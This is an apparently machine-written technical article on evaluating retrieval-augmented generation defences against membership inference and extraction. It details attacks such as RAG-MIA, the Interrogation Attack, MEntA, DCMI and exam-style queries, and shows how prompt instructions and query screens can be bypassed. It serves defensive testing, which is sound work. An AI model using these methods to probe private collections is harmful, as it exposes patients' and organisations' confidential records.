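# Testing Retrieval Defences Against Attackers Who Reword Their Queries

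## Retrieval systems, their leaks and their protections

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a query using documents that the system fetches from a collection when the query arrives. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a Facebook research team in 2020. It lets an organisation use a general-purpose model on its own files without retraining the model. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two commercial examples: Ada Health's symptom checker, which draws on a proprietary clinical knowledge base, and Vodafone's customer-service assistant. Users of both systems type into a text box and never see the underlying documents.

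A retrieval system's answers depend on the documents it retrieves, so someone who asks carefully can learn which documents a private collection holds, and sometimes what they say. Operators can choose from several protections, many of which are static defences, meaning rules that stay the same whatever the attacker has asked before. Researchers have often tested these defences only against fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker, who changes the queries in response to the defence or to earlier answers, is a harder test.

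### One query, with and without the document

A hypothetical clinic holds 5,000 letters and leaflets that people can query through a chat window. One letter records that a patient, Mr K., began methotrexate for psoriasis in March, stopped in May after a blood test showed raised liver values, and switched to adalimumab in June.

Before anyone sends a query, the system splits each document into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Texts on related subjects have vectors that are close together. Mu and colleagues explain that chunk size is a compromise, because a chunk that is too large blurs its central topic and one that is too small breaks up the sense. Mr K.'s letter is short enough to fit in a single chunk.

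Now a query comes in: what did Mr K. take after methotrexate? The same embedding model turns the query into a vector, and the retriever (the component that ranks documents by closeness to the query) compares it with the stored ones. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The retriever passes on the k highest-scoring documents, where k is small. Some systems add a second model that re-orders this shortlist. The system then puts the chosen chunks and the query together in a prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from the supplied text. The language model then writes the answer.

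With k = 3 and made-up scores, the clinic's system might behave like this:

| | Letter in the collection | Letter absent |
|---|---|---|
| First document | Mr K.'s letter (0.84) | Another patient's methotrexate letter (0.63) |
| Second document | Another patient's methotrexate letter (0.63) | Leaflet on psoriasis drugs (0.61) |
| Third document | Leaflet on psoriasis drugs (0.61) | Letter about liver tests (0.58) |
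| Answer | Adalimumab, from June | "I don't know", or a list of common alternatives |

Both columns use the same model and the same query, and differ only in whether the letter is among the 5,000 documents. The retriever returns three documents however poor the match, so when the letter is absent the model works from the closest other documents, and it may decline to answer, generalise or guess.

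The first half of this chain is very reliable. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, built queries around the text of 2,000 documents in their collection, and the retriever fetched the exact document more than 95% of the time. The second half is less reliable because the model can guess correctly. Adalimumab is a common choice after methotrexate, so a model might name it without having the letter. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that in many cases the underlying model could answer questions about a document without access to it. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the letter is in the collection. The month of the switch would be better evidence than the name of the drug because it is harder to guess.

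### Learning that a document exists, and learning what it says

Membership inference means deciding from a system's answers whether a given document, the target, is in its collection. In most experiments, the attacker already has the target's text and wants only a yes or no. Extraction, a more ambitious aim, means recovering the content of documents the attacker does not already have. Extraction queries must steer the retriever towards interesting material and also get the model to reproduce what the retriever found. *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a separate part of the query for each task. With 250 such queries about named diseases, it got GPT-3.5-turbo to reproduce 148 relevant pieces of text from a collection of doctor–patient dialogues.

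Membership inference can do harm even though the attacker already has the text, because it reveals that a particular collection holds it. The harm depends on the collection. A record at a general hospital reveals little about a person, while a record at an addiction clinic reveals a diagnosis. US law makes a similar distinction. Under a rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the answer to an impermissible request for patient records must not reveal that an identified person has been treated for substance use. The same rule lets a facility acknowledge a patient's presence if the facility is not publicly known solely as a place for such treatment and the acknowledgment does not reveal the disorder.

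Government archives faced this problem long before language models existed. The Office of Government Information Services (2024) traces the reply "neither confirm nor deny" to a journalist's request about a secret CIA project involving a ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer. Confirming that records existed would have officially acknowledged the project. USPS, the US postal service, tells its records custodians to use the reply when acknowledging the records would itself cause the harm, and says they need not search for the records in such cases. A reply given without a search is safe because it cannot depend on what is in the files. A RAG system searches before it answers, so its reply can depend on what it finds.

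Naseh and colleagues point out that manuals and compliance guidelines are harder targets than personal records, because several documents may contain the same information and an answer does not identify a particular one. Anderson and colleagues note that membership inference also has a legitimate use, since the owner of a text could use it to prove that someone had added the text to a collection without permission.

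### Where the protections sit

Some protections act on the collection itself. The operator can strip names out of the letters or restrict who may query them. Both are sound where they fit, but a chatbot that serves patients from patient records needs at least some of the information or access they remove. The protections below leave the documents unchanged and act while the system handles a query.

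The earliest defence is query rewriting, in which a language model rewords the user's query before retrieval. Operators often want this anyway, to correct typing errors and clarify ambiguous requests, and it can also break an attack that relies on exact wording. Screening happens at the same point: a classifier, often another language model, labels each query as ordinary or suspicious so that the system can refuse the suspicious ones.

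After the retriever scores the documents, the system can hide one that closely matches the query. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drops the top-scoring document when its score is too far above what the other scores would predict, then answers from the rest. In the clinic's case, a top score of 0.84, with the others near 0.6, might trigger this rule and remove Mr K.'s letter from the prompt.

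Two more protections apply when the model writes its answer. The operator can add instructions to the prompt that forbid the model to quote the retrieved text or confirm what it contains. The system can also add noise, which is random variation in the scores or in the model's choice of words, so that any single document has less influence on the output. Differential privacy is a form of this protection that puts a mathematical limit on that influence. The operator can also limit use of the whole pipeline, for example by capping how many queries one account may send in a day.

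Researchers have proposed many protections, but many of them are untried. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG, scored each proposed protection for maturity, and found a clear gap between what is proposed and what is mature. Surveys also classify protections differently, so the same defence can appear under two names. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, group them by stage of the pipeline, while Nguyen and colleagues group them by mechanism (changing the input, detecting attacks, adding noise).

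### Who rewords, and what changes

Reformulation here means an attacker's rewording of a query. It takes two forms with different effects. One is paraphrase, which requests the same fact in new words. If the first query was "What did Mr K. take after methotrexate?", a paraphrase would be "Which medicine replaced Mr K.'s methotrexate?" If the first answer was "adalimumab", the second very likely will be too, and the attacker will have learned almost nothing more. Attackers use paraphrases to get past a rule that reacts to particular words.

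A new question about the same document would be "What did Mr K.'s blood test show in May?" The model could get this right or wrong independently of the drug's name, so the answer provides fresh evidence about whether the letter is in the collection. *E-MIA* (2026) gives the system an exam, with questions in four formats tied to different details of one document, and uses the overall result as the membership score. Testing a defence only against paraphrases does not show whether it works against this kind of attack.

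The literature uses "paraphrasing" for both defences and attacks, which makes the distinction harder to follow. Nguyen and colleagues list "query paraphrasing" among the defences. *ALDEN* (2026), which concerns extraction, also uses "paraphrasing before retrieval" to mean something the system does to each incoming query. However, *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) reports results with "paraphrased queries" where the attacker has only a paraphrased version of the text.

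A statement that an attack "survives paraphrasing" could mean that it works even after the system has reworded the attacker's queries, or that it works even when the attacker lacks the exact text. A reader judging a defence has to check which of these the experiment supports. The attacker chooses a reformulation and can discard it if it fails, whereas the system rewrites queries out of the attacker's sight, using a method the operator picks.

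### What a fixed rule leaves in place

The first membership attacks on RAG systems date from 2024. In May, Anderson and colleagues published RAG-MIA, which directly asks the system whether it has the target document. *Generating Is Believing (2024)* followed in June with an indirect method that submits the first half of a document and measures how closely the answer resembles the original.

A RAG-MIA query contains the text of the target document and a yes-or-no question about whether that text is among the retrieved material. If the document is in the collection, the text causes the system to retrieve it and the question leads the model to confirm this. Anderson and colleagues tested this on medical dialogues and on company emails, with 8,000 documents in each collection and 2,000 held out. With Llama 3 8B and the medical dialogues, the answer was yes for 95% of the documents in the collection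 and 20% of those outside it.

They then tried the simplest kind of defence, two instructions telling the model not to repeat its context and not to say whether a given passage appears in it. Llama's figure fell from 95% to 9%, though this does not by itself show that the problem is solved.

The other results are less encouraging. With a second model, Flan-UL2, the instructions raised the attack's AUC (the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member) from 0.81 to 0.85. They cut correct yes answers from 100% to 67% but false ones from 61% to 2%, so a yes became better evidence of membership. For Llama, a stricter defence that also moved the retrieved documents into the system section of the prompt reduced the AUC on the emails to 0.51, about the same as guessing. But when the attacker could also read the model's word probabilities, the AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 without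 any defence. The instructions had changed the model's answers, but the probabilities still depended on whether the document was in the prompt. These models are small and now old, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. Anderson and colleagues called for tests with adaptive attacks.

Rules that depend on wording have the same problem earlier in the pipeline. When Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o screen queries from several attacks, it flagged every RAG-MIA query but only 1.2% of those from their own Interrogation Attack, which uses natural questions about a document's content. Query rewriting is limited as a defence because it has to preserve a query's meaning, or it would spoil the answers for ordinary users, and the retriever matches on meaning. In one of their examples, the rewritten version of a question about the sealed outer shell of a spherical robot keeps the robot,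 the shell and the request for a yes or no answer.

A defence that judges queries one at a time can also miss an attacker who combines several answers. In the clinic example, the system might answer a detailed question about Mr K. correctly 80% of the time if it holds the letter, and 30% of the time if it does not, through guesswork and similar letters. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the letter is there. But an attacker could ask ten different questions and conclude that the letter is present if at least six answers are right. If the questions succeed or fail independently, this method detects about 97% of letters that are present and wrongly reports about 5% of absent letters as present. Mr K. himself could have asked any of the ten questions, so examining them separately gives no good reason to block any of them. To stop this attacker, a defence has to make each answer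 depend less on whether the system holds the letter, or track what the ten answers reveal together.

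## Defining the attacker and the measure of success

The ten-question attack on the clinic assumed an attacker who knew enough about Mr K.'s letter to write the questions, could send all ten and saw every answer in full. Changing any of these assumptions could change whether a defence is judged to work. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call such a set of assumptions a threat model, and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They wrote for people who test image classifiers, but their reasoning applies to retrieval too. Without a threat model, either no experiment could count as evidence against a defence or almost any experiment would.

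### What the attacker holds, knows and sees

Three studies of membership inference against RAG systems made these choices:

| | Anderson and colleagues | Naseh and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the attacker holds | An email (up to 1,000 characters) or the patient's half of a medical dialogue | The full document | The full document |
| Knowledge of the system | Nothing about the models or the prompt | Nothing about the models, the prompt or any query rewriting | That it uses retrieval, but not which defences are active |
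| What the attacker sees | A yes-or-no answer; in a second setting, word probabilities as well | The text of the answer | The text of the answer |
| Queries per document | 1 | 30 | 5 |

It is natural to assume that the attacker has the full document if the attacker is a publisher who suspects that someone copied its text into a collection, or a former employee who kept a contract. The assumption fits the clinic less well, because someone curious about Mr K. is more likely to have heard his own account of the treatment, which amounts to a paraphrase of the letter. That is enough for a question about the drug, but not for one about the exact liver value. Someone who knows only that the clinic treats psoriasis has no specific document to target, so their goal can only be extraction. A defence that withstands an attacker with the full text will probably withstand one who has less, but a defence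 that withstands the weaker attacker may still fail against the stronger one.

The attacker may also need other documents as examples for deciding how high a score must be before calling a document a member. The attacker in Naseh and colleagues owns some documents that are known to be outside the collection. Nguyen and colleagues stress that their attacker holds the candidate document and nothing else from the database. Yet they suggest choosing the cut-off on a calibration set, by a criterion such as balanced accuracy, which requires both known members and known non-members. In the second setting of Anderson and colleagues, the attacker reads word probabilities and also trains on some of the system's real members and non-members. That attacker got past the strictest prompt defence, but because they had both advantages, the probabilities may not fully explain the success.

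Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The operator may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can recover it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each answer meets both conditions, but a fixed similarity cut-off does not, because an attacker can find it by sending queries of varying closeness and watching where the answers change. The tester should give whoever builds the attack the defence's code and settings, plus a separate collection to practise on.

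None of the attackers in the table knows the defence this well. An attack that succeeds without taking any account of the defence shows that the defence is weak, but when such an attack fails, a better-informed attacker might still succeed.

An attacker sees the system's refusals. Naseh and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues lower a document's score when the system replies that it does not know, so a tester who discards refusals as failed queries loses evidence that a real attacker would use. The tester should also check whether the product exposes word probabilities, similarity scores or links to retrieved documents, and give the attacker exactly what it exposes. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model does not break the defence, though it may show that the defence has limited practical use.

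The query budget needs two figures, the number of queries per target document and the total. Thirty questions about one patient may pass unnoticed, but an attacker who checks 1,000 candidates at that rate sends 30,000 queries. The number of accounts also matters, because an attacker can spread queries across several to stay under a quota.

### Why replaying old attacks proves little

The case for adaptive testing comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, with tiny changes that make a classifier mislabel them. Many attacks find those changes by following the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to each part of the input. Carlini and colleagues recount that some defences only disrupted the gradients. Existing attacks failed, so the defences looked strong, but an attacker could still find adversarial examples by other means.

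*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the defence later changes, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and the tester needs a new one.

Researchers largely took this advice, but it was not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They tested thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common fault in those evaluations was reusing an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks used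 known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

Those attackers could see inside the classifier, which an attacker at a chat window cannot do, so the same thirteen out of thirteen should not be expected against retrieval defences. But researchers can still make the same mistake when testing them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how an environment will change, classifies a study as non-adaptive if it tests a fixed attack on a fixed defence. Under its rule, such a study cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence or can iterate.

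The equivalent mistake in retrieval would be to test a new query screen by replaying RAG-MIA. The GPT-4o screen described earlier would have passed that test, although it missed nearly all of the Interrogation Attack's natural questions.

In retrieval, "adaptive" can refer to two abilities, and testers should state which the attacker has. An attacker can design the questions around the defence before sending any, or can choose each question based on earlier answers. Nguyen and colleagues use neither ability, because they write their questions in advance and use the same ones whatever the defence. Their results against defended systems are therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

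A weak attack can make any defence look good, so Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the attack succeeds on a similar system without the defence, that its success grows with its budget, and that the adaptive version beats every older attack. If ten questions reveal no more than one question does, the tester should suspect the attack before crediting the defence.

A tester who runs several membership attacks should combine their scores by a rule fixed in advance, then measure the combined attack. For image classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests running many attacks and counting the best result for each image, which is reasonable when the attacker can see whether the classifier got the label wrong. Someone guessing at membership cannot see whether the guess was right, and counting a document as found whenever any attack flags it also accumulates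 the false alarms of every attack.

### Two measures and a base rate

A membership attack usually gives each document a score, such as the number of questions answered correctly, and calls the document a member if the score reaches a cut-off. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack calls members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. In the clinic example, with 80% of answers correct if the letter is there and 30% if it is not, the choice of cut-off has these effects:

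| Correct answers needed, out of ten | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 4.7% |
| 7 | 88% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 68% | 0.16% |

Plotting the two rates against each other for every possible cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUC is the area under that curve. In symbols, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(member's score > non-member's score) + ½ P(scores equal)

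The clinic attack has an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC summarises the attack's performance at every cut-off, including those not in the table.

The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate describes one point on the curve. The tester allows, say, 1% of non-members to be wrongly called members and reports what share of real members the attack then finds. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue for reporting this figure at very low false-positive rates, because AUC averages over error rates that no practical attacker would accept. In their hypothetical example, an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of about 0.51, even though those 0.1% have lost their privacy completely. A simple attack they tested on an image classifier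 was right 60% of the time overall but found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

AUC and the share of members found at a low false-positive rate can rank RAG attacks differently. Naseh and colleagues compared their Interrogation Attack with one that asks the system to fill in masked words, using Llama 3.1 and TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about COVID-19. The Interrogation Attack had the higher AUC (0.927 against 0.850), but at a 1% false-positive rate it found 29% of members, while the masked-word attack found 48%. Someone choosing a test attacker by AUC alone would have picked the one that is worse at confident identification.

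Small query budgets cause a further problem at low false-positive rates. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, with Phi-4 as the language model, the Interrogation Attack with 30 questions found 89% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran it with five questions on the same collection and model, and it found none, although its AUC was 0.915. They call results like this a critical failure of the attack. A likely cause is that five yes-or-no questions produce too coarse a score. If the system answers all five correctly for 2% of non-members, even the strictest cut-off wrongly flags that 2%, which is above the 1% limit. The studies also used different retrievers, so the budget may not explain the whole gap.

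Neither measure shows how far an attacker can trust a positive call, because that also depends on how many of the candidates are members. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 candidate letters, of which 1% are in the clinic's collection, with an attack that catches 50% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 50 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Of its 149 positive calls, 50 are right, or about 34%. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the general formula, in which π is the share of candidates who are members:

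precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Experiments often make half the candidates members, and in that case 98% of the candidates flagged by the same attack would be members. The rates in this example are realistic. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, with Llama 3.1, the Interrogation Attack found 51% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, with an AUC of 0.966.

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, show why an even split between members and non-members is usually unrealistic, using the example of an epidemic in which the members might be the patients admitted to one hospital and the non-members everyone else in the city. However, an attacker who already has good reason to think that Mr K. attends the clinic starts from a probability well above 1%, and a positive call then deserves much more trust. A tester should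 therefore report precision for several values of π. When π is 1%, 17% of the clinic attack's positive calls are right with a cut-off of six and 81% with a cut-off of eight, but the higher cut-off misses nearly a third of the letters that are there.

Sample size also limits how precisely a test can measure the false-positive rate. With 1,000 non-members, a rate of 1% means ten false positives, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. That uncertainty alone means the 34% in the example could be anywhere from about 22% to 51%.

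### Controls for a valid test

Members and non-members must come from the same distribution. If all the members are letters from 2025 and all the non-members are from 2026, an attack could do well just by telling the years apart. Anderson and colleagues and Naseh and colleagues drew both groups at random from the same datasets. A tester who controls the collection can also test each document twice, once in the collection and once after removing it. This only requires updating the retrieval index, whereas a trained model would have to be retrained.

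Near-duplicates in the collection can make non-members look like members. If the clinic's collection lacks the target letter but holds a follow-up that repeats it, the system will answer most of the questions correctly and the attack will record a false positive. Naseh and colleagues removed documents whose TF-IDF similarity to a non-member reached 0.95. TF-IDF compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. Some overlap remained, and for one non-member in SCIDOCS the retriever returned the same similar document for all 30 questions. Removing duplicates gives a cleaner measurement, but real collections often contain follow-up letters and revised drafts, so a second run with the duplicates left in is a better guide to the errors an attacker would face.

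The tester should set the cut-off on separate data. Jebreel and colleagues tested image classifiers trained to avoid overfitting. When they chose cut-offs on stand-in models to give a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the average rate on the target models was 0.033%. When members made up 1% of candidates, average precision was about 67%, compared with 100% when they set the cut-offs on the targets. Retrieval scores may transfer better or worse. Nguyen and colleagues describe a held-out calibration set, but they calculate their reported accuracy at the best cut-off on the ROC curve, which overstates it. Their AUC figures don't have this problem because AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

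A defence must also avoid interfering with ordinary users, so the test needs benign queries written for the same collection. Naseh and colleagues took theirs from general question-answering and medical-chatbot datasets, while Nguyen and colleagues used the queries that accompany each test collection. The accompanying queries make a harder and more realistic test, because a clinic's real users ask about what is in its letters. Detectors that look for a close match between query and document are especially prone to false alarms on such queries.

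Finally, the tester should repeat the attack with retrieval switched off. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1, using the same questions. The AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.493 on NFCorpus, from 0.936 to 0.524 on SCIDOCS and from 0.801 to 0.483 on TREC-COVID. Their attack starts every query with a summary of the target, and they read the result as proof that the summary alone does not produce the signal. The control is more useful for checking that the member and non-member documents are comparable. With retrieval off, the collection cannot affect the answers, so an AUC well away from 0.5 would mean that the two groups differed in some way other than membership.

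A model may know something about the documents even when the AUC is near 0.5. In one case Naseh and colleagues describe, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 23 of 30 questions about a non-member document without retrieval. They also found that giving Llama unrelated documents made its answers worse than giving it none. A run with retrieval off therefore cannot replace a run with retrieval on and the target document missing, so a careful test includes both.

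For others to compare its result, a test report must state the attacker's goal, what text the attacker holds (including any known members or non-members), what the attacker knows of the defence, and whether the questions adapt to the defence or to earlier answers. It must also list everything the attacker sees, including refusals and probabilities, and give the number of accounts, queries per target and total queries. The report must identify the collection and the versions and settings of the language model, the retriever and the defence. It must give the number of members and non-members and explain how the tester chose them and handled duplicates. The results must include the AUC and the true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate, with the uncertainty in each, as well as the precision at stated shares of members and the data used to set the cut-off. The report must also give the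 same results without the defence and without retrieval, and show the defence's effect on false alarms and answer quality for benign queries.

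## Building a test attacker that rewords its questions

An attacker who wants to avoid RAG-MIA's giveaway question has to ask about the document's content instead. Naseh and colleagues require every such question to retrieve the target document if the collection holds it, and to be one the system can't answer correctly without that document. A question that fails either requirement tends to get the same answer whether or not the document is there, so it wastes a query.

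### Questions that find the document and depend on it

The two demands conflict. "What did Mr K. take after methotrexate?" will retrieve the letter, but its answer is easy to guess. "In which month did the patient change drugs?" is harder to guess, but it could match hundreds of the clinic's letters. The usual solution is to combine a short description of the document, which stays the same throughout the attack, with a question about one detail, which changes with each query.

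Retrieving the target document is easier than getting the language model to answer correctly about it. When Naseh and colleagues sent two-part queries to systems that held the target and did no query rewriting, the retriever returned it for at least 96% of the queries on each of three collections. RAG-MIA, which pastes in the document's own text, did only slightly better. They therefore attributed most missed members to the language model, which answered wrongly even with the document in its prompt.

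Nguyen and colleagues tested the other requirement by replacing their document-specific questions with general ones on the same topic, which a system could plausibly answer without the document. They left the rest of the attack unchanged. With Llama 3.1, the AUC fell by 0.109 to 0.214, depending on the collection.

A tester can check both requirements before looking at any attack results, by logging whether the retriever returned the target and counting how many questions the model answers correctly without it. A real attacker can't see the retriever's log but can approximate the second check by asking a public model the questions and dropping the ones it answers correctly, so a test attacker should do the same.

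### The Interrogation Attack

Naseh and colleagues use the language model GPT-4o to read the target document and write a one-sentence description full of its keywords. The same model then writes 30 yes-or-no questions about different details. For Mr K.'s letter, these might include whether he stopped methotrexate because of a liver test and whether he changed drugs in June. The attacker puts the description in front of each question and asks for "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

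Next, the attacker needs to know the right answers. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, answers all 30 questions with the document in front of it, and its replies become the reference answers. The attacker then sends the queries to the target system and computes a score:

S = (number of correct answers − λ × number of "I don't know" replies) / n

Here n is the number of questions and λ sets the size of the penalty. A wrong answer scores zero, and an "I don't know" scores below zero. The reasoning is that a system with the document in its prompt will usually attempt an answer, so a refusal is stronger evidence than a wrong answer that the document is absent.

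Suppose that with Mr K.'s letter in the collection, the system gets 26 questions right and 2 wrong, and declines to answer 2. Without the letter, it gets 13 right and 7 wrong, and declines 10. Counting only correct answers gives scores of 0.87 and 0.43. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.80 and 0.20, which are further apart.

The penalty works only if the target system answers "I don't know" when the retrieved text does not contain the answer. The researchers instructed their systems to do this, but a product that guesses instead would give the attacker less information. A tester should therefore copy the real product's instructions rather than the researchers'.

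A system can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. If most of the reference answers are "yes", a model that tends to agree with its users will also score well on documents it has never seen, so a tester should check that the two answers are roughly balanced. It also helps to have a person check a sample of the reference answers, since a correct reply will be marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong.

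Naseh and colleagues put the cost of preparing the attack at $0.017 per document at January 2025 prices, so a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would cost about $34, plus the cost of running the target system. They warn that a text of two or three lines may not support 30 distinct questions, and that very generic documents make poor targets.

### MEntA and the entailment test

MEntA, the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, keeps the description at the front of the query but replaces the yes-or-no question with an open one, such as why Mr K. changed treatment and what he took instead. A model writes five of these questions in advance, covering the beginning, middle and end of the document. Each answer is at least a sentence long, so it can reveal several details.

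Open answers are harder to mark. MEntA treats each sentence of an answer as a separate claim and passes it, with the target document, to a natural language inference model. Such a model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counts as a hit if entailment is the most probable of the three for at least one claim. The same model compares each claim with seven ways of saying "I don't know", and the answer counts as a refusal if any claim matches one. The score is the number of hits minus the number of refusals, divided by the number of questions.

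This removes the need for reference answers, because the attacker only has to check whether the document supports the reply.

It also makes the score less sensitive to wording than the word-overlap method in *Generating Is Believing*. Suppose the clinic's system replies that Mr K. "came off the tablets in spring because of a problem with his liver". This shares few words with a letter recording that he stopped methotrexate in May after a blood test showed raised liver values, but it follows from the letter. "Mr K. switched to adalimumab in September" shares nearly all its words with the letter but contradicts it. Word overlap would score the first reply too low and the second too high. Rewording usually doesn't change what a text entails, so an entailment score should stay reliable whether the rewording comes from the attacker, the system or the model's own style.

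Comparing embeddings, as the retriever does, improves only partly on counting words, because embeddings mostly capture topic. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a claim that the excerpts lacked detail about certain chemicals had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the document but an entailment probability of only 0.24. The claim was on topic but revealed nothing. The example shows that similarity is a lax standard, but it isn't a false positive, because the document was in the collection.

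They also ran the attack with cosine similarity in place of entailment, counting an answer as a hit if its similarity to the document was at least 0.7. Entailment gave a higher AUC with all four language models. The comparison would be more convincing if they had tuned the 0.7 cut-off for each model, since a poorly chosen cut-off could account for some of the difference.

An answer that repeats the description from the query will also pass the entailment test, because the description came from the document. This raises the scores of both members and non-members, so it makes the two groups harder to distinguish but doesn't create a false difference between them. Long answers are also more likely to contain at least one supported claim. When Nguyen and colleagues required several supported claims per answer, the AUC stayed roughly the same.

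### Altered queries and exams

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DCMI*, tackle a different problem, which is that the retriever also returns other documents and these can push the answer either way. Their attacker sends two queries. One contains the target text and asks whether it is right. The other asks the same about a version in which a language model has replaced a few words, about 6% of them, with their opposites. The attacker subtracts the second result from the first:

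score = f(original) − f(altered)

If f is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", a score of 1 means the system accepted the original and rejected the altered version. The attacker then classifies the document as a member. Neighbouring documents are too loosely related to the text for a few changed words to matter, so their influence should be about the same in both queries and cancel out, and only the document itself should lead the system to reject the altered version.

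The headline AUC of 0.974 comes from an attacker who could read the system's output probabilities and had 1,000 known members for tuning. The system also used Flan-T5, a language model that suits short questions of this kind. When the attacker saw only text answers, from Llama 2 with a collection of medical dialogues, the AUC was 0.753, compared with 0.542 for RAG-MIA. Gao and colleagues also set up two commercial-grade platforms with the same dialogues, where the AUC was 0.744 (MaxKB) and 0.633 (Dify). The subtraction itself raised the AUC by about 0.07 in the main setting.

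DCMI queries are easier to screen than natural questions because they follow a fixed format with the target text pasted in, but a tester can still use the method's central idea. Someone running the Interrogation Attack could ask, in separate queries, whether Mr K. changed drugs in June and whether he changed in September. If the system says yes to both, the answers show only that it tends to agree.

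*E-MIA* goes further in choosing what to ask about, building its exam from five kinds of detail: precise values such as numbers and dates, names and technical terms, definitions, titles and section markers, and conditions or causal links. A language model turns these into fill-in-the-blank, single-choice, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, seven of each by default. A program marks the answers by fixed rules, so no second model has to judge them.

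In the final score, filling blanks counts for 31%, multiple choice for 30%, single choice for 21% and true or false for 17%. These weights came from measuring how well each format separated members from non-members on development data. Their order also fits the odds of guessing correctly, since a blank is very hard to fill by luck and a random true-or-false answer is right half the time.

The exam had the strongest results of the four attacks. Across three collections and four language models, its AUC ranged from 0.982 to 1.000, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it identified between 91% and nearly 100% of members. It uses 28 questions, though its AUC levels off at around 20 to 24.

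### Why several answers beat one

All of these attacks except DCMI use many questions and add up the results. Under certain conditions, no other method does better than adding.

Call an answer supporting if it agrees with the document, and suppose each answer is supporting with probability p₁ when the document is a member and p₀ when it is not. Suppose also that the answers are independent once membership is fixed. If S of the n answers are supporting, the result is more likely for a member than for a non-member by a factor of

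Λ = (p₁/p₀)^S × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − S)

With the clinic's figures of p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.3, each supporting answer multiplies Λ by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and every other answer multiplies it by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. It doesn't matter which questions got the supporting answers, so Λ depends only on their count S and rises with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, setting a cut-off on Λ finds the most members for any given false-positive rate. Since Λ rises with S, this is the same as setting a cut-off on S. Nguyen and colleagues use this argument to justify counting hits.

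| Questions | Supporting answers required | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 5 | 4 | 74% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Asking five questions instead of one cuts false alarms by a factor of ten and finds only slightly fewer members. Increasing the number to fifteen reduces false alarms further and also finds more members than five questions do.

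A question's usefulness depends on the gap between p₁ and p₀, not the size of p₁. A question that the system answers correctly for 90% of members does not help the attacker identify members if the system also answers it correctly for 90% of non-members. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about tests for harmful outputs. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models cannot distinguish between them.

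Real questions differ in how easy they are to guess, and then the best test is a weighted count. The weight for a question is

w = ln[ p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁)) ]

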